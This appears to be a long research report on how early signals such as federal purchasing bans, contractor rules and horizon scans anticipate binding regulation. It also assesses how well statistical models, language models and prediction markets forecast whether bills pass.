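In August 2018 Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Section 889 barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, China's two largest telecoms manufacturers, and put narrower limits on three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The ban took effect on 13 August 2019. A year later agencies also had to stop contracting with companies that used the equipment as an essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract.

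Next, in March 2020, Congress barred phone and internet companies from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) placed on a "Covered List". The first list, in March 2021, named the same five companies as section 889, according to Mondaq's *FCC Modifies Equipment Authorization Rules for Certain Chinese Manufacturers*.

The Secure Equipment Act, which became law on 11 November 2021, extended the restrictions to private buyers. Almost all electronic products need FCC authorisation to be imported or sold in the United States, and the act required the FCC to stop approving equipment on the list. The agency froze new approvals on 11 November 2022, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans the Import and Sale of Chinese Equipment* (2022), and released its full rules two weeks later.

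The lead time depends on which dates a scorer chooses.

| Starting point | Time to the Secure Equipment Act | Time to the freeze on approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 becomes law, August 2018 | 3 years 3 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Ban on federal purchases takes effect, August 2019 | 2 years 3 months | 3 years 3 months |
| FCC opens its rulemaking, June 2021 | 5 months | 1 year 5 months |

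For a shop or phone company, the most useful figure is probably the 4 years and 3 months between section 889's purchasing ban and the freeze. The ban came nearly three years before the FCC opened its rulemaking, so it gave much more warning than the formal procedure did.

Section 889 also predicted the content of the rule well. Like section 889, the FCC rule covered all telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but equipment from the other three companies only for uses such as guarding government buildings. The agency added that it would approve nothing from those three until it had accepted their plans for keeping their products out of such uses. It did not revoke existing approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023), so the 2022 rules left older models on sale.

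The purchasing ban may not have caused the market ban. Covington's *FCC Bans Untrustworthy Communications Equipment from the US Market* (2022) attributes the laws partly to worsening relations between the United States and China, which could have produced both bans. The sequence also did not depend on suppliers testing a standard and then asking Congress to apply it to their rivals. The security argument for the purchasing ban applied to private networks too, and much of the cost fell on foreign manufacturers. Congress also set up a programme to reimburse phone companies for replacing the equipment.

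Something similar happened to Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using its products, and in June 2024, about six and a half years later, the Commerce Department banned it from selling them in the United States. Congress's bans on buying Chinese-made drones rest on a similar security argument.

### Purchasing rules that stopped at suppliers

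In January 2014 President Obama asked Congress to raise the minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $10.10. The next month he ordered the increase for workers on new federal contracts, but Congress did not pass the general increase. The general minimum was still $7.25 in 2025, according to *Federal Contractor Wage Rollback in 2025* by All In One Posters, which sells workplace notices.

President Biden raised the minimum wage for federal contractors to $15 in a 2021 order, and yearly adjustments took it to $17.75, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Labor Revises Federal Contractor Minimum Wage* (2026). That was almost two and a half times the general minimum. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 14 March 2025.

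Obama's order is still in force, but it mainly covers contracts that the government made or renewed between January 2015 and January 2022 and has not renewed since, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage*. The number of workers it covers should therefore shrink as those contracts end. The order's minimum wage rose to $13.65 in May 2026, and an October notice set it at $14.05 from early January 2027, as Christ (2026) reported in *DOL to up minimum wage to $14 per hour for federal contractors*.

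An executive order of this kind may even be evidence that a general law is unlikely. Presidents often use contract terms because Congress won't pass what they want, and the next president can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

A purchasing rule may not spread to everyone else even after decades. President Johnson ordered federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring in 1965. Congress never extended that duty to employers in general, and in August 2026 the Labor Department issued rules removing it for contractors (Golden 2026, *Labor Department issues rules axing affirmative action requirements for contractors*).

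The Pentagon has had trouble enforcing its cybersecurity terms even on its own suppliers. Suppliers that handle sensitive information must follow 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In January 2020 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to check that they do. According to Corp! Magazine's *Contractors Struggle to Understand DoD Cybersecurity Mandate*, a simpler version followed in November 2021, a proposed rule in December 2023, a final rule in October 2024 and the first contract terms in November 2025. Contract terms don't always need a public comment period, but these still took almost six years, longer than the time between the purchasing ban on Huawei and the market ban.

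The first phase let companies assess themselves. The second, due in November 2026, was to require about 80,000 companies to use an outside assessor, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. In a survey by a compliance company, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). The head of the Small Business Administration put the cost at up to $600,000, according to GovCon Wire.

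The Pentagon then received about 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The 110 controls still apply, with self-assessments and some government checks. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

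Because so few suppliers were ready, few had a reason to want their rivals to bear the same burden. A forecaster could therefore watch how many suppliers have complied. Some may lobby for a general rule once most have complied, but while most are still struggling, they are more likely to lobby against the purchasing rule itself.

In December 2020 Congress barred federal agencies, with some exceptions, from buying internet-connected devices, such as cameras and sensors, that don't meet NIST's security standards. No general federal law appears to have followed, and in 2024 the FCC adopted a voluntary label for consumer devices instead. This case is harder to explain because the purchasing rule came from a statute, as the Huawei ban did, and the security argument applies to private buyers too. Britain moved from a voluntary code in 2018 to binding rules for consumer devices in April 2024.

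### When the market changes but the law doesn't

A purchasing rule can change what private buyers do without leading to any law. Simcoe and Toffel looked for this effect in green building. From 2001 on, dozens of Californian cities required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard. The usual standard was LEED, a certificate that a nonprofit awards to buildings with enough points for features such as water efficiency. Irvine, for example, required it in 2005 for new public buildings larger than 5,000 square feet.

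Simcoe and Toffel started with 735 Californian cities and compared 26 that had adopted such a policy by 2008 with 180 that had not. They matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how green the residents were. The matched groups also had similar incomes, education and voting records on environmental measures.

For each year a policy was in place, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than those in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, but they divide the yearly increase by 7.4, the average city's total registrations over all eight years. The percentage would be much larger if they divided by registrations in a typical year.

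The evidence is weaker when comparing the same cities before and after they adopted a policy. Registrations still rose faster afterwards, but the difference was within the margin of error. The effect was clearer in 80 cities that bordered an adopter but had no policy of their own. They gained about 0.15 more private registrations a year than their matched cities. This is hard to explain by planning officials favouring green projects, because those cities had no green policy to carry out.

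Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and builders to learn the standard, while architects and builders were waiting for clients who wanted it. Cities with a policy gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year, though that estimate is less certain. The effect on developers was no stronger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the policies worked by making people aware of LEED. Some developers may also have expected a legal requirement and prepared for it early.

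The purchasing rule was a good sign of private demand for a company selling efficient windows, but the 26 cities were false alarms at that point for someone forecasting law, because Simcoe and Toffel had left out seven cities whose policies also bound private builders. By 2008, 40 Californian cities, including those seven, had some kind of green building policy. Even if all seven had begun with a purchasing rule, only about one in six of the 40 would have moved on to a private mandate by then.

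California's statewide green building code took effect in August 2009 and became mandatory in 2011. If each city counts as a separate case, all 26 purchasing rules could now count as successful predictions. But the code also applied in cities that had never had a purchasing rule, so having one has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't help predict which cities the code would cover. If each state counts as a case, California is only one, and we can't tell from it whether the cities' policies helped bring about the code.

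The change in private practice could have either helped or hindered the code. Builders who already met the standard had less reason to oppose the code, but legislators may see less need for a law when the market is changing without one. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming similar effects where the government is a small customer. In construction it is a large one, paying for about 26% of maintenance and repair work.

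### How to count purchasing rules

No one seems to have counted purchasing rules and recorded what happened to them. The examples above can't be used to estimate precision, because well-known successes and failures are not a representative sample.

A researcher could start a list of purchasing rules with the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government contracts, where each amendment has a case number. The ban on buying Huawei equipment is FAR Case 2018-017, published in the Federal Register as *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2019). The ban on contracting with companies that use the equipment is FAR Case 2019-009 (Federal Register, 2020). Both carry out section 889, so they should count as one decision. The list would also need the Pentagon's separate contract rules to include CMMC.

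The researcher would drop changes that affect only bidding or paperwork, and contract terms that repeat a duty everyone already has. For each remaining rule, two people would independently search statutes and regulations for the same duty on companies that don't sell to the government, and note whether anyone had revoked the original. If the true precision were 10%, a sample of 200 rules would usually give an estimate between 6% and 14%. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the researcher would also need a comparison group, such as duties that members of Congress proposed for the whole market when no purchasing rule existed.

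With a ten-year window, only rules from 2016 or earlier can have a final score by the end of 2026, so section 889, from 2018, is excluded. Adding it because its outcome is already known would inflate the precision, since rules from 2018 can already count as successes but not yet as failures. Most purchasing rules for AI are even newer.

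## What is horizon scanning, and how often has it been right?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of any kind of change, done to inform decisions. It can pick up laws that start in a court case or a laboratory result, which someone watching only pilots, guidance or purchasing rules would miss. Companies and governments have scanned for about fifty years, but they have rarely checked how their scans turned out.

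### Weak signals

The idea came from business. The 1973 Arab oil embargo surprised many companies. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management scholar H. Igor Ansoff pointed out that individual firms had faced similar surprises since the early 1950s. A weak signal is information that suggests a change is coming but is too vague to show what form it will take. A firm that waits for clear information may have no time left to respond, so Ansoff wanted firms to start with cheap, flexible preparations and commit more money as the information became clearer. In *Strategic issue management* (1980), he described systems for responding to both strong and weak signals as they arrive, instead of waiting for the next planning round.

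*Revisiting Ansoff's Weak Signals*, a literature review, finds that the concept of a weak signal is still unclear and that there is little research on how to analyse a signal after spotting it. The unclear definition makes weak signals hard to score for accuracy, because if the definition is vague enough, anyone can find a signal that came before any given law.

### Molitor's sequence

Graham Molitor, who ran government relations for the food company General Mills, made the much bolder claim that new laws emerge through a regular sequence, so a forecaster who tracked it could tell roughly when a law would come. He described the method in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Choosing Our Environment* (1976) and published it in 1977 as *How to Anticipate Public-Policy Changes*. He said that most issues in the United States took at least ten years to go from first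 appearance to final implementation. He told the senators that he could anticipate specific policies ten years ahead "with a very high degree of accuracy".

| Stage | What happens | What Molitor tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Isolated incidents add up to a pattern of abuse or excess | The point where there are too many to ignore |
| Authorities | Experts and victims start to speak about the problem | The first few advocates, usually fewer than 12 |
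| Publications | The idea moves from specialist journals to the popular press | Journal articles, which often come one to six years after an expert first raises the idea |
| Organisations | Groups form, usually local ones first | The number of groups, their members and their money |
| Jurisdictions | A few governments pass a law, and others follow if it works | The first four to six countries |

In the last stage, policies spread from one country to another. Molitor plotted each stage over time and expected an S-shaped curve. When the curves steepened together, he thought the issue had gained so much momentum that it would be very hard to stop.

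His example was scurvy, a disease that killed sailors who went without fresh fruit. In 1747 the naval doctor James Lind showed that citrus cured it, and he published the result in 1753. The Admiralty ordered a daily ration of lime juice for the navy in 1795, and the Board of Trade ordered citrus rations for merchant seamen in 1865. Only the 1865 order bound people outside government, so binding regulation came 118 years after Lind's experiment.

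Molitor told the story to show how slowly governments used to act, but it also shows a problem with his method. His timeline records that a commander of East India Company voyages showed in 1600 that scurvy was preventable, which makes the lead time 265 years. Nobody in 1600 or 1747 could have told from the order of events whether a law was ten years away or two hundred. The timeline also includes no campaigning organisations or early-adopting countries, so his example lacks two of the five stages.

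Molitor said he had tried the model on several hundred past issues and found it "amazingly accurate". He did not say how many of those issues had never led to a law, or how close a predicted date had to be to count as right. If he mostly chose issues that had become law, his test was biased toward successes.

He did make one forecast that someone could have scored. After interviewing about 100 officials and private experts in Scandinavia, mainly in Sweden, he counted just under 1,000 consumer issues on which the US federal government had not yet acted. He predicted that it would act on a substantial portion of them within 20 years or so, by about 1996. Sweden had already acted on many of them, often two to ten years ahead of the United States. Nobody appears to have checked the list since, and a scorer would have to decide whether "substantial" meant 200 new laws or 600.

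In another part of the record that the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works printed, Molitor called workers' participation in running companies one of the most fundamental issues facing business. He said West Germany, France, Italy, Norway, Denmark and Sweden were far along, with laws that gave workers places on company boards and advisory groups. Six countries is the top of his range for early adopters. Fifty years later, Congress has still not required private companies to give workers board seats. Molitor set no date for an American law, and he cited scholars who thought the change might take several hundred years, so his forecast can't be shown to be wrong. But anyone who took the six countries as a sign that a US law would follow within 20 years would have been wrong.

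By 2010 Molitor had expanded the model to 22 steps, which he described in the Journal of Futures Studies. More steps give a forecaster more things to watch, but they also make it easier to fit the model to any law after it has passed.

### How a scan works

Modern scans make less ambitious predictions about dates. Suppose a housing ministry wants to know which problems in rented homes may need new rules in the next ten years. It first sets the scope of the scan, meaning the subject, places and period it will cover. If the scope covers only buildings, the ministry may miss fires in e-bike batteries, which start as a product-safety issue but soon become a problem for landlords.

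Next the team chooses its sources. Official sources are reliable but tend to give short notice. Brazil's health horizon scanners search a register of clinical trials, the websites of three drug regulators and two specialist databases, according to *Horizon scanning in Brazil*. According to Futures Garden's *Legal Foresight*, the UK Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2024) sorts the search under seven headings: social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal and ethical. For example, the headings help a team of lawyers look beyond legal news.

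Next, the team filters the items by removing duplicates, old news and anything outside the scope, then cutting the list to a readable length. Unless it keeps the discarded items and checks on them later, it won't know what it missed.

The team then groups the remaining items under headings. A fire report, an insurer's refusal to cover a block of flats and a city's storage rule might all go under one heading. A team that uses broad headings will look more accurate without knowing more. For example, some new rule on "battery safety" is almost certain within ten years, while a rule against charging e-bikes in hallways is much less likely.

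Each cluster then gets a rating for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5. Some teams multiply the two, and others weight several criteria, as in *Multi–Criteria–Decision–Analysis (MCDA) for the Horizon Scanning of Health Innovations*. Multiplying can hide important differences. An unlikely disaster (likelihood 1, impact 5) and a near-certain nuisance (likelihood 5, impact 1) both score 5, although the first calls for a contingency plan and the second for a small budget. Likelihood ratings can be checked against later events only if the team defines them, for example by stating a probability and a deadline, such as "a 60% chance of a binding rule by 2031".

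Finally, the team reviews the list, usually about once a year, to move issues up or down and add new ones. This review would be a good time to compare old ratings with what happened.

### Who rates the issues

Many teams ask a panel of experts to rate issues, and the best-known way to do this is the Delphi method. The experts rate each issue separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone the spread of ratings with the reasons for the extreme ones, and the experts rate again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity stops a senior member from swaying the others, and the written reasons let one person with unusual knowledge change the group's mind. The ratings usually converge, but that doesn't prove they are more accurate, since some people move towards the middle just to avoid standing out. Linstone and Turoff's handbook on the method includes a variant called the policy Delphi,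 which seeks the strongest opposing views instead of a consensus.

A panel of battery-fire experts may know very little about which bills can pass. The bellwether method instead interviews people who follow politics closely. The Harvard Family Research Project, which evaluated social programmes, developed it to find out whether a foundation's grants were helping to get universal preschool onto California's political agenda. The project interviewed policymakers, advocates, people from academia and think tanks, journalists, business representatives and funders.

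The interviewees knew the subject was education policy for children, but not that it was preschool. Interviewers first asked which three issues, of any kind, were at the top of the state's agenda. If several people mention preschool unprompted, that is better evidence of political attention than if they agree it matters when asked directly. Later questions narrowed to preschool and included how likely the policy was within five years.

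Answers to that five-year question are forecasts, but the project's description of the method gives no accuracy figures. California voters rejected a universal preschool measure in June 2006, and the state did not commit to a free year of school for all four-year-olds until 2021. An interviewee who said in 2005 that universal preschool was likely within five years would have correctly predicted the direction of policy but expected the change too soon. Advocates and funders may also overrate an issue's chances because they are working for it, so it makes sense to report their answers separately.

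### Government scanners

Governments have made scanning part of their own work. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Singapore set up its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. The European Commission made foresight a political priority in 2019, and in 2021 it added foresight to the toolbox that officials use when they prepare laws. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a framework for emerging technologies with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (which includes horizon scanning), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation.

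The UK set up a body just for regulation, the Regulatory Horizons Council, whose outside experts advised ministers on the rules that new technologies would need. The Regulatory Innovation Office, launched in October 2024, has since taken over its work. In 2021 the council advised that fusion power plants should not need nuclear site licences, and the Energy Act 2023 wrote that into law. Counting this as a successful forecast would be misleading, because the council was helping to bring the law about.

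These bodies can be short-lived. Sweden, Molitor's favourite early adopter, set up a committee called Komet in 2018 to spot regulatory problems with new technology, and it closed in 2022 when the government changed, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators, a set of country assessments. In the United States, House rules have required committees to study forecasts in their fields since 1975, but First Branch Forecast's *Foresight* reports that Congress has used foresight less than the other branches.

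Companies can also buy scanning software. Futures Garden lists products such as CUBE and FinregE, which track regulatory changes across hundreds of sources. These tools can be useful to a bank's compliance team, but much of what they find is already a proposal or a final rule.

The usual evidence that horizon scanning works is a success story. Futures Garden cites Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2021, which requires large companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses. Futures Garden claims that weak signals pointed to the law for years, and that law firms with foresight skills prepared their clients before the first draft. But lawyers did not need to search for weak signals, because the German government had publicly said in 2016 that it would consider a law if fewer than half of large companies made such checks voluntarily by 2020.

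### Accuracy in health care

Health agencies scan for new medicines and devices so that hospitals can prepare for them, and a few have checked their own results. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, studied the Spanish network that scans for health technologies other than drugs. They compared the 338 technologies it identified between 2016 and 2023 with those that later had a full assessment, the detailed study of benefits and costs that health systems use to decide what to adopt. In a preliminary analysis of the main sources, 31% of the technologies had been fully assessed, and the network had identified each of them three years earlier.

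The 31% measures precision, and it is probably too low. If assessments come three years after the network finds a technology, those it found after 2020 could not have been assessed by the end of 2023. If it found about the same number each year, only technologies from the first five of the eight years had enough time to be assessed, and the corrected figure is about 50%.

The result could also be biased in the opposite direction. The network that runs the scan carries out assessments too, so it may have assessed some technologies because its own scan had flagged them. The study doesn't report a hit rate, which would require counting the assessed technologies that the scan missed.

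Singapore's check is a weaker test of accuracy. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that the national agency identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023 and evaluated 20 in depth. Fourteen of the 20 (70%) were in fields that a Canadian agency had listed among its top ten trends for 2022. This measures agreement between two agencies, which may have read the same journals and made the same mistakes. The fields, such as wearables and artificial intelligence for diagnosis, are also broad. Without knowing how many of the other 1,683 technologies were in the same fields, we can't tell whether 70% is higher than a random selection of 20 would give.

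*Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation* (2023) calls scanning "a reliable method" for informing legal, regulatory and purchasing decisions. These two studies provide too little evidence to support that claim. They are also hard to compare with others because, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes, there is no standard for reporting how a scan identified, selected and ranked its items.

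Health scanning is also easier than scanning for regulation. New drugs have to go through registered trials and an application to a regulator, so scanners can start from a nearly complete list of candidates. There is no such list of problems that might one day lead to a law, so even if the Spanish figure were exactly right, it would not apply to a ministry's scan.

### Is it fair to ask for a score?

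No government appears to have gone back to an old regulatory scan and published a count of how many of its issues led to binding rules. The main defence is that scans are meant for preparation rather than prediction, though this doesn't cover Molitor, who promised accuracy. Futures Garden describes legal foresight as preparation for a range of possible futures, and *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026) makes a similar point about Ansoff, who cared more about a firm's readiness to respond than about its forecasts.

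The defence is partly right, because a warning can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. If preparing for a possible rule costs a company $20,000 and would save it $1 million should the rule come, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the rule is above 2%. If 5% of the issues on a scan's list lead to rules, the company should prepare for all of them. If only 1% do, preparing for 50 issues costs $1 million and saves $500,000 on average. So even someone who cares only about readiness needs to know roughly what share of the listed issues lead to rules.

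False alarms also take up attention. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that debating hypothetical technologies uses up ethical attention that present problems need. David Guston, a defender of foresight, replies that this treats foresight as prediction, when its aim is to build the capacity to adapt. But even with that aim, a ministry that spends its time on 50 issues that come to nothing has less time to adapt to the one that matters.

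A ministry could also test whether a scan widens its officials' attention beyond the issues they already expect. It could ask them to list those issues before they see the scan, then count how many later rules addressed issues that were on the scan but not on their list.

Hits alone would not be enough to judge a scan's accuracy. In a hypothetical scan, a team collects 1,000 items, keeps 50 and discards 950. Ten of the 50 lead to a binding rule, so precision is 20%, which sounds good compared with 4% for the discarded items. But 4% of 950 is 38, so the scan caught only 10 of 48 rules and missed almost four in five. Readers of the final report would not see those misses, because it would include only the 50 items the team kept.

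The hardest objection is that scans, like warnings of currency crises, can change what they predict. If an industry reads a scan's warning about battery fires and fixes the batteries, the scan may count as a false alarm even though it was useful. Futures Garden asks how anyone can judge success without knowing what would have happened otherwise. This is a real difficulty for a famous scan by a powerful ministry, but it matters much less for a small company's private scan, which nobody else reads, so private scans may be the best place to start tracking accuracy.

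## How well do statistical models, language models and prediction markets forecast legislation?

Forecasts about bills are easier to score than forecasts about the items on a horizon scan. Each bill has a number, a date of introduction and an official record of what happened to it, and there are so many bills that a few lucky guesses won't produce a good score. But models of bills give less lead time, because they can't be used until a legislator has introduced a bill.

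### How often bills become law

Few bills in Congress become law. *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (Nay, 2017) reports that 2,513 of 68,863 bills (3.6%) became law between 2001 and 2015. The rate was 4.3% for House bills and 2.5% for Senate bills. Bills about AI have done no better. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found 558 bills with titles about AI among 82,967 from the Congresses since 2015, and 14 of them (2.5%) had become law. The latest Congress was still sitting, so a few more may become law.

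State legislatures pass a far larger share of their bills than Congress does. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that state legislators introduce over 100,000 bills a year and enact more than 30% of them. On average, 41% of bills reach the floor from committee. The share is under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas, so a forecaster should start from the record of the legislature in question.

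As with the lists of state policies and Chinese pilots, not every success in the congressional data is binding regulation. For example, the data include a subject category for commemorations. Some bills are also counted as failures even though Congress put their content into a larger bill, which Nay notes is especially common for tax bills.

### What 98% accuracy is worth

Dean Sonderegger, an executive at the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, wrote on the legal news site Above the Law that an AI system from Skopos Labs had predicted with 98% accuracy whether bills would become law. Wolters Kluwer had partnered with Skopos Labs on a product for lawyers. Answering "no" for every bill would have been right for 96.4% of the bills in Nay's data and 97.5% of the AI bills that Le and colleagues found.

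The gap between 96.4% and 98% could still matter. In 1,000 bills with Nay's mix, about 36 become law, and a model with 98% accuracy makes 20 mistakes. If all 20 are laws it missed, it identifies only 16 of the 36. If all 20 are false alarms, it identifies all 36, and 64% of the bills it flags become law. A lawyer would find the second model much more useful, though both are equally accurate. If Congress enacted only 2% of the bills in the test, a model that predicted every bill would fail would also be 98% accurate.

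Sonderegger also reported 99% accuracy in predicting whether a bill would pass its first chamber. That is harder to match by always answering "no", because about 13% of the federal bills in Eidelman and colleagues' data reached the floor. But the figure depends on when Skopos Labs made its forecasts, which the article doesn't give. A vote is much easier to predict the day before it happens than when the bill is introduced.

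Three other measures work better for rare events. The first is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen law a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed bill. A model that always answers "no" scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model could halve all its probabilities and keep the same score.

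A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often bills become law, so that about 70% of the bills it gives a 70% chance are enacted. But a forecaster who gives every bill the base rate is also well calibrated, even though those forecasts don't show which bills are more likely to become law.

The Brier score rewards both qualities, but it looks impressively low when laws are rare. Giving every bill a 3.6% chance scores 0.035, so a model's score means little unless compared with that baseline. Nay also reports log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes without an upper limit. A version of Nay's model that used only bill titles gave some bills a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and its log loss was infinite.

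### Models from before today's language models

The best-known models of bill passage date from 2012 to 2018, so their scores don't measure how well current AI can forecast legislation. Their findings about which information helps will probably hold up longer.

In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) predicted whether a bill would get out of committee, first from facts such as its sponsor and then from its wording as well. According to The Monkey Cage's *Congress's Magic Words* (2012), once the model had the words of a House bill, the sponsor and other details improved its predictions surprisingly little. Bills containing words linked to spending, including "authorize", were more likely to survive.

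Nay predicted whether bills would become law in a test close to real forecasting. For each Congress from 2001 to 2015, the model learned only from earlier Congresses and then gave every new bill a probability. It used the bill's text and its context, such as the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the number of co-sponsors and the month of introduction. To score the text, Nay fitted one language model to past laws and another to failed bills, measured whether each sentence of a new bill was more like the laws or the failed bills, and averaged the results over the bill.

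| Information used | AUC, bill as introduced | Brier score, bill as introduced | AUC, newest version | Brier score, newest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.021 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Past rate for the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |

On the day of introduction, the full model's Brier score was about 17% better than the base rate's. The invented pilot in the scoring example, which had a likelihood ratio near 4, gave a similar improvement. The model using text alone had a Brier score no better than the base rate's, although it ranked the bills better.

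The scores for the newest versions are much higher, but few forecasters could have had those versions in time. For a bill that became law, the newest version may date from shortly before Congress passed it. About 87% of bills never changed after introduction, because they went no further, so a revised text is a sign that the bill is moving, like a committee vote.

Another problem is that Congress can replace a bill's text after the model makes its forecast. The model gave the bill that became the Affordable Care Act a 23% chance at introduction and 60% on its newest text, against a base rate of 5%. But at introduction the bill was a short measure on housing taxes for service members, so the 23% forecast had nothing to do with health insurance. The Senate later used the bill to carry the 906-page health law. The model did better on the 296 other bills that named the Affordable Care Act in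 their titles, many of which tried to repeal or amend it. It gave them an average chance of 3% at introduction, and none became law.

Eidelman and colleagues at the policy-data company FiscalNote used about a million state bills to build separate models for each chamber. The models predicted whether a bill would reach the floor, not how the vote would go or whether the bill would become law. The full model was right 86% of the time, with an AUC of 0.85, using only information from around the time of introduction. Guessing the more common outcome in each state was right 68% of the time on average. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee decisions, raised the model's accuracy to 94%.

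Their test was easier than Nay's. They split the bills into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine, so a model could learn from bills introduced after the one it was predicting.

### Who sponsors a bill and what it says

Eidelman and colleagues also tested their models with some of the information left out. The wording of a bill's title and short description alone gave 73% accuracy. Facts about the sponsors gave 76%, and facts about the committee and the bill's history gave 81%. All the facts without the wording gave 85%, and adding the wording raised accuracy by just over one percentage point.

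That seems to contradict Yano and colleagues, who found that knowing the sponsor added little predictive value beyond the text. Eidelman and colleagues used about 35 words per bill, which probably understates what the full text would add. But Nay used the full text, and context still predicted better than text at introduction. Nay also tested on much more data than Yano and colleagues, though on a different outcome. For a new bill, looking first at the sponsor and the committee seems safer.

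Party was among the strongest predictors. In Nay's model for new bills, the share of the chamber that belonged to the sponsor's party mattered about as much as the text. Sponsors who had served longer also did better. The most useful predictors varied widely by state. Having a sponsor in the majority party was the most useful sponsor feature in Wisconsin, which has strong parties, but among the least useful in Texas. Having sponsors from both parties was one of the five most useful predictors in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but ranked below 200th in Pennsylvania and Minnesota.

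In House bills on climate change, Nay's model linked the words "impacts" and "effects" with success, and "warming" and "global" with failure. Replacing the second pair with the first would not necessarily improve a bill's chances, since the words may only reflect who writes such bills and what else is in them.

None of these models included pilots, purchasing rules or the number of states with a similar law. Their results show how well the steps of the formal process, beginning with the first, predict its outcome. Le and colleagues come closest to answering whether earlier signs would improve the forecasts.

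### Language models that may already know the answer

A large language model can read a bill and estimate its chance of passing without special training, but its training data may include the outcome. For example, a model trained in 2024 may have been trained on news reports about whether a 2023 bill passed. Le and colleagues tried to keep their models from using such information by giving them only evidence dated before each decision, but this doesn't remove what the models learned in training. When asked directly about outcomes, some of the models, especially DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, produced facts from after the cutoff date.

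The test of passage forecasts covered 99 AI bills from several legislatures, 38 of which had become law. Forecasts were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of laws and the share of failed bills classified correctly, so always answering "no" scores 50%. A rule based only on whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 86%. Language models given the bill's text scored lower, at 80%, even when the prompt included past enactment rates. Adding a list of earlier events related to the bill raised their score to 89%.

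The last result is some evidence that early signs help, since the whole improvement came from the 36% of bills with any recorded earlier events. But the lead over the simple rule is only 3 points, or two to four of the 99 bills. Many of the events also came from analyses published after the bill's date. An analyst who already knows that a bill passed is more likely to mention the events that led to it, so the list may have partly revealed the outcome.

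A more elaborate system that combined the answers of several language-model agents scored 96%. But 64% of the bills date from before its models finished training, so it is impossible to tell how much of that score reflects forecasting rather than recall. The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses language models to play the part of that parliament's members and predict their votes. Accurate vote predictions would be of limited use for most American bills, which die before anyone votes on them. Le and colleagues also had simulated companies and agencies argue for up to 20 rounds to predict who would gain or lose from a policy. The discussion did not reliably improve the forecasts, and a single prompt that covered everyone at once did better than separate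 agents.

The cleanest safeguard is to make the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The next Congress opens in January 2027. A researcher could randomly sample 1,000 of its bills, record a model's probability for each on the day it is introduced, and score the forecasts two years later. At Nay's base rate, about 36 of the bills would become law. That would be enough to show that a good model beats the base rate, but not to show which of two good models is better.

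### Betting on the CLARITY Act

Masur and Nash considered prediction markets as one way to make regulation easier to predict. On Polymarket, the largest source of published odds on the bill below, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 48 cents is read as a 48% chance.

The CLARITY Act is a US bill that would set rules for trading cryptocurrency. Its odds on Polymarket were 48% on 1 July, when the investment bank Jefferies was warning that the Senate had only 20 legislative days left before its recess (Mathew, 2026, *CLARITY Act Senate Passage at Risk, Jefferies Warns*). By 15 September, the price for enactment in 2026 was 19% (Francis, 2026, *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*). On 10 October, Polymarket's figure was 5% (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%*).

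In September, traders also gave the bill a 53% chance of winning a majority in the Senate. If it needed a majority to become law, the two prices imply that its chance of becoming law with one was about 36%. That is plausible, since a contested bill usually needs the votes of three-fifths of the Senate.

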